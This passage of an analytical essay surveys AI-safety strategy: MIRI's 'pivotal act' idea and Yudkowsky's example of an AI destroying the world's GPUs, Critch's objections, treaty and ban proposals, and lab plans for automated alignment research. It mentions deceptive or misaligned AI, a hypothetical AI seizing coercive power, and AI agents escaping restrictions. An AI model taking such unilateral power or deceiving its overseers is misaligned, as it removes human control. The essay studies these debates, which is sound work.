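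The argument for a pivotal act is that several groups will eventually be able to build an AI that could destroy humanity. If one of them builds a safe AI, the others can still build unsafe ones. So unless something else stops them, the group with the safe AI has to use it to end the danger.

Arbital returns to the deck of cards to show how much an act must achieve to be pivotal. Red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for catastrophic ones. An act that improved the odds of drawing a red ace by a single percentage point, from 50% to 51%, would be well worth doing, but it would not count as pivotal. Changing the aces in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. One example of a pivotal act is an AI copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them 10,000 times faster than normal, which would give them nearly two centuries of thinking time in a week.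 They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be short of time. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not be pivotal, because neither would resolve the alignment problem.

The definition is deliberately strict, because researchers who want funding can connect almost any project to the survival of humanity. Someone studying unemployment among truck drivers could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race. Arbital excludes arguments that work through a large pool of general benefits, such as "friendliness of nations toward each other". A single world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is only a borderline case.

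This is a sensible precaution against self-serving grant applications, but it also excludes most of politics. Treaties, norms and public trust usually work through many contributions that each shift the odds a little. A commenter in a later debate complained that the definition rules out asking which small shifts would together change the situation, or valuing a process that gets some fraction of developers each year to take safety seriously.

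MIRI (2017) put the idea of a pivotal act at the centre of its published worldview, in an appeal for donations. Its staff worked backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have to come first. Humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wants, since anyone who rushes to lock in a vision of the best future will probably get it badly wrong. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", during which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI expected that ending it would take a new technology, and that AGI would arrive before any other technology that could do so. So a project would have to build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed for a small set of science and engineering tasks. To do that safely, the project would need a lead over its rivals and a thorough understanding of how its system solved problems. That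 understanding would depend on researchers having steered towards comprehensible designs early on, which was the part MIRI worked on.

Some readers took the list for MIRI's own plan. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a member of its staff explained that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. (It had once meant to. Its founders set it up in 2000 to create a friendly AI themselves.)

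MIRI's conditions for the leading project include strict security, secrecy about research, a commitment to the common good and "trustworthy command". According to the clarification, trustworthy command means that everyone in charge understands the danger, and that non-technical leaders can't interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. A commitment to the common good includes enough moral humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good. MIRI didn't think any existing project met all its conditions. People who believed that a good algorithm was sufficient would not need these organisational requirements. But the requirements only cover how the project is run internally. MIRI accepted that the builders might be anything from a startup to a multinational collaboration, and its list doesn't require them to get anyone else's permission before they act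 on everyone's behalf.

### Why graphics processors

By 2022 Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone and makes the best-known case for a pivotal act.

He first considered the option not to build. He argued that if the leading group holds back, others will catch up, because the chips that run AI are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He guessed that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be. If all the powerful actors refrained together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. He also thought building only weak, harmless systems was useless. A sponge is perfectly safe, he wrote, but building one doesn't stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later.

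His most important claim was that there are no weak pivotal acts. Stopping every other group from building AGI takes a lot of power, and a system with that much power can't be safe by being weak. If a modest step could stop them, people could take it now, without waiting for AGI. This argument is strong if the step has to work against the wishes of everyone it stops. If governments agree to be stopped, much less power might be enough, so the argument depends on his view that agreement is unlikely.

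To illustrate the power required, he used the example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI systems. He said that he didn't advocate this, that making a system do it safely would be needlessly difficult, and that it mildly overestimated the power a real pivotal act would require. He chose it because the pivotal acts he knew of were all too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss in public, and he wanted an example he could truthfully disown. He also used it to test other people's alignment proposals, asking whether they could align a system powerful enough to do something on that scale. He thought many clever-sounding ones couldn't. In *AGI Ruin*, the example serves more to show that alignment is hard than to recommend a course of action.

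The essay's unusual definition of success makes it harder to cite for the strong version. Yudkowsky wrote, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He didn't require an AI with perfect values, and he didn't care what method anyone used. Alignment is therefore sufficient for survival, but only by definition. A critic who quotes him as believing that alignment would save the world should check whether by "alignment" he means a property of a model or everything needed for people to survive.

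### Critch's objections and the replies

Two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI, published *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he denied that the leading group therefore has to stop them itself. In the usual argument, the leading group allows the other projects to continue, but Critch wanted to say that "the world" allows them to.

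Critch pointed out that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who didn't think they were possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch was even willing for humanity to develop emergency means of disabling hardware running an out-of-control AI, but he didn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to use them.

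He also objected that the intention does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that plans to attack its competitors' property has to hire people who will tolerate the plan, and they will tend to distrust outsiders and eventually one another. Staff leave, and news of the plan spreads. Rival companies, afraid of what the first one might do, race harder and take more risks. If the company does build powerful AI, its staff will be under pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them, and the AI might be deceptive or otherwise misaligned.

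John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the world had seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, and had plenty of ideas for regulating it, but still hadn't banned it. He argued that AI should be harder to ban, because everyone knows what a plague is and there is far more money in AI. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that ought to be vastly simpler. Another commenter suggested that states might respond differently to AI, because they protect themselves and would be threatened by a convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government, whereas pathogens mostly threaten individuals.

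Wentworth's more general complaint was that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. That is true, but Wentworth didn't make the comparison either. He said that aiming to act alone raises the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how other groups would react, but he gave no estimate to support this. A year later he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping dangerous AI work, though he still didn't expect a ban.

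One commenter argued that companies already have so many reasons to race that a rival's intentions make little difference. That seems plausible for companies chasing profits. It is less convincing for governments, which may tolerate a foreign competitor but not one that plans to disarm them.

The most damaging objection came from a commenter who asked what would happen the day after the chips were destroyed. The commenter argued that every government would regard the group responsible as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their factories. To make the effect last, the group would have to hold off the world's armies and then either govern or control those who do. Wentworth accepted that destroying the chips once would not count as a pivotal act unless something also prevented people from making new ones. He suggested that an act might avoid provoking governments, but he admitted that his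 examples weren't meant to be realistic. If the commenter is right, the political problem remains, because a small group of engineers would have to run a world government. That would require a far more general AI than the "minimal" one MIRI had in mind.

Critch offered an alternative that June in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he wanted many institutions and states to bring it about in pieces. He gave the example of a worldwide system, built by several countries and companies, that would detect rogue AI and shut down the machines running it. He argued that trying to coordinate would be safer and more practical than relying on one laboratory, though he didn't claim that the attempt would succeed.

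Yudkowsky asked who would run this system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said that he had chosen a frightening example in order to be honest, and that Critch's sounded milder only because it was vague. It's a good point, since any arrangement that reliably stops everyone from building dangerous AI needs some coercion. But it matters a great deal who is in charge. A laboratory that has disabled everyone else's computers answers to nobody, whereas a treaty body answers to the states that created it, which can amend its rules or withdraw.

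### Solutionism of a different kind

These writings do not fit the strong version as critics usually put it. Someone who thinks technical alignment is enough has no need for a pivotal act. People proposed the idea because they saw that a perfectly aligned AI in one laboratory leaves everyone else free to build a different one. Casper raised the same objection with his example of image generators, but MIRI's circle had been discussing the pivotal act as an answer to it years earlier.

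They recognised that stopping other people from building AGI is a political problem, but they still looked for a technical solution. A pivotal act makes the probability *q* used earlier almost irrelevant, because only one project has to follow adequate safety practices if its AI can stop all the others. This approach is closer to solutionism in Morozov's original sense than anything in a typical paper on training methods. It has the fault he complained of, because it turns a contested question about who may use overwhelming power, and with whose consent, into an engineering question about how to build the system that would use it.

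In the authors' defence, MIRI's list only postpones politics, because the point of ending the acute risk period is to give humanity time to decide on its future without a deadline. But the group that ended it might not then give up its power, and "moral humility" is a weak guarantee that it would. The authors also considered governments and concluded that they would fail. Critics can argue that this was too pessimistic, or that it justified something dangerous, but the authors didn't make the mistake Selbst and colleagues described, of starting with a model and never thinking to look beyond it.

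*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* shows how much the strategy depends on that pessimism, because it follows the same reasoning to the opposite conclusion. It argues that if nobody performs a pivotal act, governments will need to regulate AI even after someone solves alignment, because careless groups could still run an unsafe superintelligence. But rules that keep advanced AI away from almost everyone could also keep it away from the leading laboratories, and nobody would need to solve alignment as long as those rules held. This conclusion assumes that governments could enforce such rules indefinitely, which Yudkowsky denied in 2008.

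### How typical these views were

In 2008 very few people worked on the problem, so Yudkowsky's chapter represented a good part of the field, but that soon changed. By 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had given mainstream machine learning researchers an agenda with no pivotal act in it. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, its author first heard people discussing the term in 2020 and saw it catch on after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. He thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition, so many of them probably meant something looser than Arbital's definition.

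Critch's estimate is the most useful one from the time, although it is only an impression. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AGI laboratories to shut one another down by force, and more who joked about it in ways that were hard to read. He did not think they were a majority even in the communities around effective altruism and the forum LessWrong, where MIRI's influence was strongest, and he said that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to accept the argument. In the debate under Critch's second post, however, one participant described sharp turns and pivotal acts as the "orthodoxy" on LessWrong and said that readers there tended to dismiss gentler proposals as too optimistic. Both impressions could be accurate, since a view can dominate discussion on a forum even if most people who work in the field do not hold it.

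These writings are evidence for the strong version among MIRI and the people it influenced up to 2022, but they provide little evidence about company researchers who trained models and never planned to use one against a competitor. Even MIRI didn't keep to the strategy. By 2023 it had largely lost hope that anyone would align a powerful enough system in time, and it began to campaign for an international halt, the kind of strategy Yudkowsky had once called impossible.

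## Alignment pessimists who call for a halt or a treaty

In 2023 Yudkowsky began publicly calling for a worldwide halt, which he had once thought hopeless. Others in AI safety were making similar demands by then, and they are the best evidence against the accusation that the field never considers leaving advanced AI unbuilt.

### Two appeals in March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published an open letter that March. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The request was narrow, since other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

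The signatories were a mixed group. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a co-founder of the company behind Stable Diffusion, along with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, the language-model critic Gary Marcus and three researchers from DeepMind. Russell is the clearest alignment researcher among them, since he helped develop a method that lets a machine infer people's preferences from their behavior. Signing did not commit anyone to much, and Musk, for example, soon had an AI company of his own.

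More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, the institute co-founder who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the companies to stop. He said their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

Support for a six-month pause is weak evidence that a researcher considers not building AI an option. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding describes the usual motive for a pause as giving safety and governance work time to catch up with AI capabilities. Someone who believed a technical solution would be enough could want a pause for that reason.

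Yudkowsky asked for much more in a TIME article published a week after the letter, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. He wrote that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but carried on because others would continue if they quit. He asked the rest of humanity to step in and help the industry "solve its collective action problem".

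Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might cause extinction, they tended to respond "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He called this saner than what he was used to hearing. This supports part of Pi's complaint, because one of the field's founders was saying that outsiders reached the obvious question faster than insiders.

### Why MIRI gave up on its own strategy

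MIRI had worked on alignment as a technical problem since about 2003. In a strategy update at the start of 2024, it announced that policy and public communication would now probably come before research. It explained that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that governments might act.

The loss of hope had begun by 2020, when Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI started in 2017 had "largely failed". The organisation spent the next two years looking for another plan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, which made the remaining time look shorter.

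The new hope came from the public. Stewart (2024) reported in *April 2024 Newsletter* that Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing. In December 2023 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone to estimate the chance of doom. MIRI still thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

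Until then, by its own account, MIRI had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, the idea behind the pivotal act. It had considered an international agreement and thought the difficulties were obvious. Selbst and colleagues wanted designers to ask whether a technology should be built before trying to improve it. MIRI made not building a goal only after two decades of trying to make the technology safe, and mainly because those attempts had failed. Critics are right that MIRI adopted this goal late, although it had considered the option earlier.

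In May 2024, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It feared that ordinary legislative bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise, so it chose to present its full demand bluntly and leave coalition-building to others. It also made what it called a less dramatic request for an "off-switch", the legal and technical means for governments to stop dangerous development if they later decided to. MIRI (2024) told supporters that it had several new teams working on the strategy by the end of the year.

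Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented from the change in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium and long term, and that it should move towards technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. A commenter objected that MIRI had despaired too soon, since by their count only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter added that physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein discarded the idea, and that alignment might likewise look hopeless until somebody found the right concepts.

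In another exchange under the update, a reader worried that if MIRI rested its whole case on alignment being hard, real or apparent progress on alignment would destroy its credibility. A commenter replying on MIRI's behalf said that its public statements emphasised other things too, but admitted that without the premise that alignment won't be solved in time, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention". For this person, at least, the case for a halt depends mostly on the technical problem.

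Yudkowsky and Soares also held an odder view, mentioned in a footnote to the update. They thought that humanity should make people smarter before attempting technical alignment, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and then leave the problem to those smarter people. Soares also thought this would be more practical, because regulators would struggle to recognise when AI development had become safe, whereas enhancing people carries far lower risks and has clearer criteria for success. Morozov would object that Yudkowsky and Soares had lost faith in one technical solution only to put their hopes in another, although this time they wanted a political halt first.

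### The book, the statement and the draft agreement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Soares, by then MIRI's president, called for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*. He and Yudkowsky argue that developers "grow" current systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can predict or control what the systems will do. The book predicts extinction if someone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI.

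The Statement on Superintelligence, which followed that autumn, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including AI researchers, public figures and ordinary members of the public, and its authority comes from that breadth. The signatures show that some researchers support a ban, but most of the signatories have no connection with alignment research.

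MIRI then tried to work out what a ban would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a draft treaty with commentary. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons at a time when few people had drafted anything concrete. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team. One of them, Peter Barnett, had earlier co-written a report arguing that training powerful AI leads to misalignment by default, so the team has a background in alignment as well as policy.

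In its draft, MIRI answers the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch in 2022 about who would run a worldwide system of control and how they would enforce it.

The United States and China would run the proposed agreement as the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI development. Scher and colleagues think the agreement needs both countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two without global enforcement might last a couple of years before a third party caught up.

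Inspectors would not have to monitor every computer, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

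To enforce the limits, member states would locate existing chips through purchase records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, Nvidia's high-end AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run for years to reach the upper limit. In monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones.

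Limiting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a system to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of average progress.

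The draft therefore restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think it is unavoidable. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. With these rules, MIRI's draft is meant to stop dangerous progress in both hardware and software, which Yudkowsky had said any joint restraint would have to do.

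Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. If anyone were caught building superintelligence, member states would apply diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally whatever other means they chose, potentially including force, to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Humanity would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They respond to the last worry by arguing that the current path carries a far greater risk of permanent authoritarian rule. If a company builds an aligned superintelligence on that path, they expect that perhaps one to ten people would control it, with hardly any public oversight. The danger they describe arises because alignment succeeded, so people who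 thought alignment was enough would not make this argument.

They also admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and they propose starting with smaller steps to build trust. They claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries implemented it, and that the political will might come later. That is arguably optimistic. But it is hard to call the draft a technical fix, because it relies on inspectors, courts, spies and diplomats far more than on any invention.

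### September 2026

The demand for a ban reached the US Congress on 3 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The announcement followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

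The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to twenty years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. The government would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad.

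Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, though the term usually means something far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Read literally, the bill might ban some models already on sale.

The sponsors of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence are progressive politicians, but some people inside the AI laboratories supported it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, named two of them, only one of whom works on safety. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes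 software at Google DeepMind and was speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published the day Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Andrea Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Miotti is a policy advocate, not a technical researcher, and founded ControlAI, which campaigns for such a prohibition.

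While world leaders met at the United Nations that week, twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for restraint but wanted enforceable measures. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

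Aguirre, a physicist, offers an alternative to superintelligence that goes beyond delay. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes blocking uncontrollable AGI while building many other kinds of AI as tools, along with the institutions to manage them. He comes closer than MIRI to asking what sort of AI people want in the first place, the question Pi thinks the field avoids. Even he, though, suggests that humanity should refrain from replacing itself with machines "at least for a while".

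The campaign with the widest reach was Team Human. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded and which also does technical research, promised to deliver the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Most of the campaign's public faces were video creators, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with more than 300 million subscribers combined. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* called for a global slowdown through international agreements. Governments would track AI chips much as they track nuclear materials, and an international watchdog would check compliance. It also noted that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked governments to make a slowdown possible.

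The creators gave different reasons for signing. One cited the July hacking incident, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third wanted to fight misinformation. They form a political coalition, and few of them have any view about alignment. Team Human is therefore weak evidence of what alignment researchers believe, but it shows how one of their organisations chose to direct its effort.

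### What happens after "until"

Großmann objects that even the people who want to stop AI expect a technical achievement to resolve the problem. He bases this on a sentence from MIRI's introductory page, which proposes stopping AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The proposals for stopping AI differ a good deal on this point.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
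|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| MIRI's strategy update, 2024 | Progress towards smarter-than-human AI | When people understand such systems far better *and* can keep them from malicious or careless actors |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, *and* the public strongly supports it |
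| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly when alignment research has a record of success over years, experts agree that the methods work, strong controls on misuse exist and a globally monitored project can proceed; leaders may add conditions on unemployment and concentrated power |
| MIRI's "About" page, 2026 | AI development "altogether" | When the alignment problem has been solved |
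| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced AI, temporarily | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, once a new agency has rules in place |

Großmann chose the simplest condition on this list. MIRI's longer documents require more. In the draft agreement, Scher and colleagues almost explicitly reject his reading, writing that other problems need attention during a halt "even if one presumes that alignment can be quickly solved". They name concentrated power, misuse and mass unemployment, and expect leaders to want years to deal with them. In the terms used earlier, the "About" page requires only that *p*, the chance that adequate safety practices exist, be high. The draft agreement also requires institutions that raise *q*, the chance that everyone who matters follows those practices.

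Still, MIRI chose the short version to introduce itself to strangers. The draft agreement also says in one place that the halt should last as long as it takes to solve "critical alignment challenges", and it gives misalignment as the main reason for a halt. It mentions the other dangers partly because they might persuade people who don't worry about misalignment. So Großmann is right that MIRI emphasizes alignment, but he overstates this when he treats one sentence as MIRI's whole view.

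His more important argument is that alignment "does not compose". He distinguishes a single AI system, a group of interacting systems, and a society where such systems operate alongside people and institutions. Even if every system at one level were aligned, harm could still arise at the next, so alignment would have to be established again there.

In Großmann's example from predictive policing, a program sends more police to a district where officers have recorded more crime. The extra officers then record more crime there, so the program sends even more officers. This can spiral even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police are present. At every step, the program does what its operators asked. He also worries about institutions that depend on participation taking effort. A public agency can read the comments that people have bothered to write, but if honest AI assistants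 each helped one citizen file comments, the agency could receive more than it can read.

Großmann also cites experiments on groups of AI agents. In one, researchers counted an agent as aligned if it kept to its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. In another, agents shared a cooperative goal but could talk privately, which sometimes led them to work at cross purposes and lowered the group's performance. These studies show that today's safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups. This is a more modest finding than the general claim because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of the studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

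A defender of MIRI could answer that these harms, though serious, fall well short of extinction, and that alignment research exists to prevent the worst. Großmann replies that this assumes people can predict which harms will become catastrophic, when small changes in a complex society can compound. He has a point about prediction, but the objection is also strong. A flooded public agency can change its rules next year, whereas MIRI wants a halt because it believes nobody will get a second try with superintelligence.

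The defender might also use "alignment" in Yudkowsky's sense, in which anyone who survives has solved it. Großmann's examples would then count as failures of alignment, and MIRI's "until" condition would cover everything that matters. But Großmann has already argued that if any harmful outcome counts as misalignment, nobody can check in advance whether a system is aligned, so nobody could say when to lift the halt. Soares similarly worries that regulators could not recognise the right moment.

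If Großmann is right that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, and governments applied MIRI's condition strictly, the halt would never end, though Großmann doesn't draw this conclusion himself. MIRI wouldn't want that outcome, because it thinks it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. But in practice its policy would be a permanent ban, which doesn't rely on a technical solution.

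Großmann's practical worry is that waiting for a solution to alignment will delay measures that people already need. That criticism is strong against companies that keep building while they wait, but weaker against MIRI, which wants building to stop until then. A halt would not fully remove the worry, because MIRI's draft lets people go on using existing models, which are behind the overloaded agencies and feedback loops he describes. He recommends monitoring, clear responsibility and more resilient institutions for these problems, and MIRI's condition for lifting the halt would do nothing to bring them about. His own proposals are also incomplete, because he treats the adoption of AI as an ongoing process to manage, with restrictions on particular uses where needed, and does not discuss leaving the most dangerous systems unbuilt.

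The claim that alignment researchers *never* consider leaving advanced AI undeveloped is therefore false, and obviously so since 2023. But few of the alignment researchers who advocate a halt want to give up superintelligence forever, and a critic could reasonably say that they treat delay as the only serious way to refuse it. The weak version of the charge doesn't fit MIRI after 2023 either, because MIRI moved its own effort from technical work to politics.

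Part of the strong version survives. Most of these people doubt that a technical solution will arrive in time, but they could still believe that little else would stand in the way if one did. The draft agreement contradicts that, but the "About" page and the commenter who would lose enthusiasm for government intervention lend it some support. The belief also seems to extend beyond MIRI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the view that everything depends on whether humanity solves alignment as "common" among people who expect superintelligence. The paper disputes that view, and its description of the view as common is an impression rather than a count.

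MIRI's history also suggests that the people who want a halt may not represent alignment researchers in general. Its leaders turned to politics when they stopped expecting technical work to succeed in time. If others did the same, the researchers who stayed in technical work would tend to be more hopeful, and a book by Yudkowsky or a treaty drafted by his colleagues would not be a good guide to what those researchers think.

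## Laboratory safety plans and automated alignment research

Jan Leike was one of the researchers who stayed hopeful about technical work. While he was leading OpenAI's effort to align superintelligence, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the plan was "pretty likely going to work". People would build an AI to do most of the work of alignment, so they would not have to solve it themselves.

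A company that responds to the danger of AI by building more AI is easily accused of solutionism. The plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published from 2022 onwards show how the laboratories and their senior safety staff divided the problem between technology and institutions. They are weaker evidence of what individual researchers believe.

### From one aligned system to the next

Leike set out the idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* in 2022. People can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, he reasoned, and a complete solution to alignment might not be among them. He proposed a smaller goal, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Researchers would aim for an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones. This approach, automated alignment research, has three steps:

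1. Developers build a system that does alignment research about as well as a human expert. It doesn't have to be smarter than the experts, because it works faster and developers can run many copies at once. It also doesn't need access to the internet.
2. People check its work, with help from AI systems they already trust. Leike was optimistic about this step because he found it much easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to think of one.
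3. Developers use the research that passes to align a more capable system, which then does the research needed to align its own successor.

Because the third step repeats, small risks can add up. Suppose each new system has a 95% chance of being as well aligned as the last, and nobody can repair a failure. The chance of getting through ten generations without a failure is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The odds in practice could be higher if later systems caught earlier mistakes, or lower if a misaligned system hid them.

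Leike was more worried that a system able to speed up alignment research would be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress in general, and that it might speed up general progress more. He thought companies would automate machine learning research anyway, so his plan would not change the overall pace much. A commenter on the post said the idea was a significant part of their optimism, but saw "tons of ways that delegating alignment can fail" and wanted people to keep doing alignment research themselves in the meantime.

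OpenAI made the idea company policy in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to use AI to help people evaluate other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

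### What the plans leave to institutions

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that aligning superintelligence "is fundamentally a machine learning problem", but a few paragraphs earlier it had said that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance. It treated alignment as a technical problem and the danger from superintelligence as a broader one, so the announcement does not support the strong claim that alignment researchers treat AI risk as purely technical.

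The announcement fits the weak version better. OpenAI gave the machine learning problem a team, a deadline and a large computing budget, but mentioned new institutions in only part of a sentence. It added that it was consulting experts from other disciplines on related sociotechnical problems. However, the announcement was also a recruitment notice for machine learning engineers, which explains some of the emphasis.

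Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had described three scenarios for how hard the technical problem might be. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. This comes close to the test proposed earlier for the strong version, which was to ask what danger would remain if alignment worked. Anthropic thought the main risks in that scenario would come from misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power, and that it might turn its efforts towards helping policymakers. Elsewhere in the essay, it said that such disruption could be catastrophic in itself. Anthropic therefore did not think a technical solution was enough.

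In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference there. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found the essay unpersuasive because it did not discuss the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and staff, or explain how its work would affect other laboratories and governments. His criticism is somewhat too harsh, because Anthropic did warn that competition could push companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, and it promised to let an outside organisation evaluate its models. But he is right that Anthropic gave far more detail about its research than about how it would resist the competitive pressures it described.

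Institutions have a much larger role in *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic. He was giving his own view, not making commitments for the company. He divided the future into three chapters. In the first, Anthropic prepares. In the second, AI systems can replace people in any job done remotely, and they do much of the remaining alignment research, which Bowman called "our homework". In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and if the main safety problems are still unsolved, it is probably too late to recover from a major error.

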